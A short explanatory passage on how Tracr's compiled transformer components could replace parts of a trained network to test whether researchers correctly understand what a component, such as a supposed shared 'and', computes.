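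*Tracr* also suggests replacing parts of a trained network with compiled components to measure how well researchers understand it. Researchers who thought that a component was a shared "and" could replace it with a compiled "and" and test the network on many pairs of features. If the replacement worked for red squares but not for blue circles, that would show that the original component did something else.
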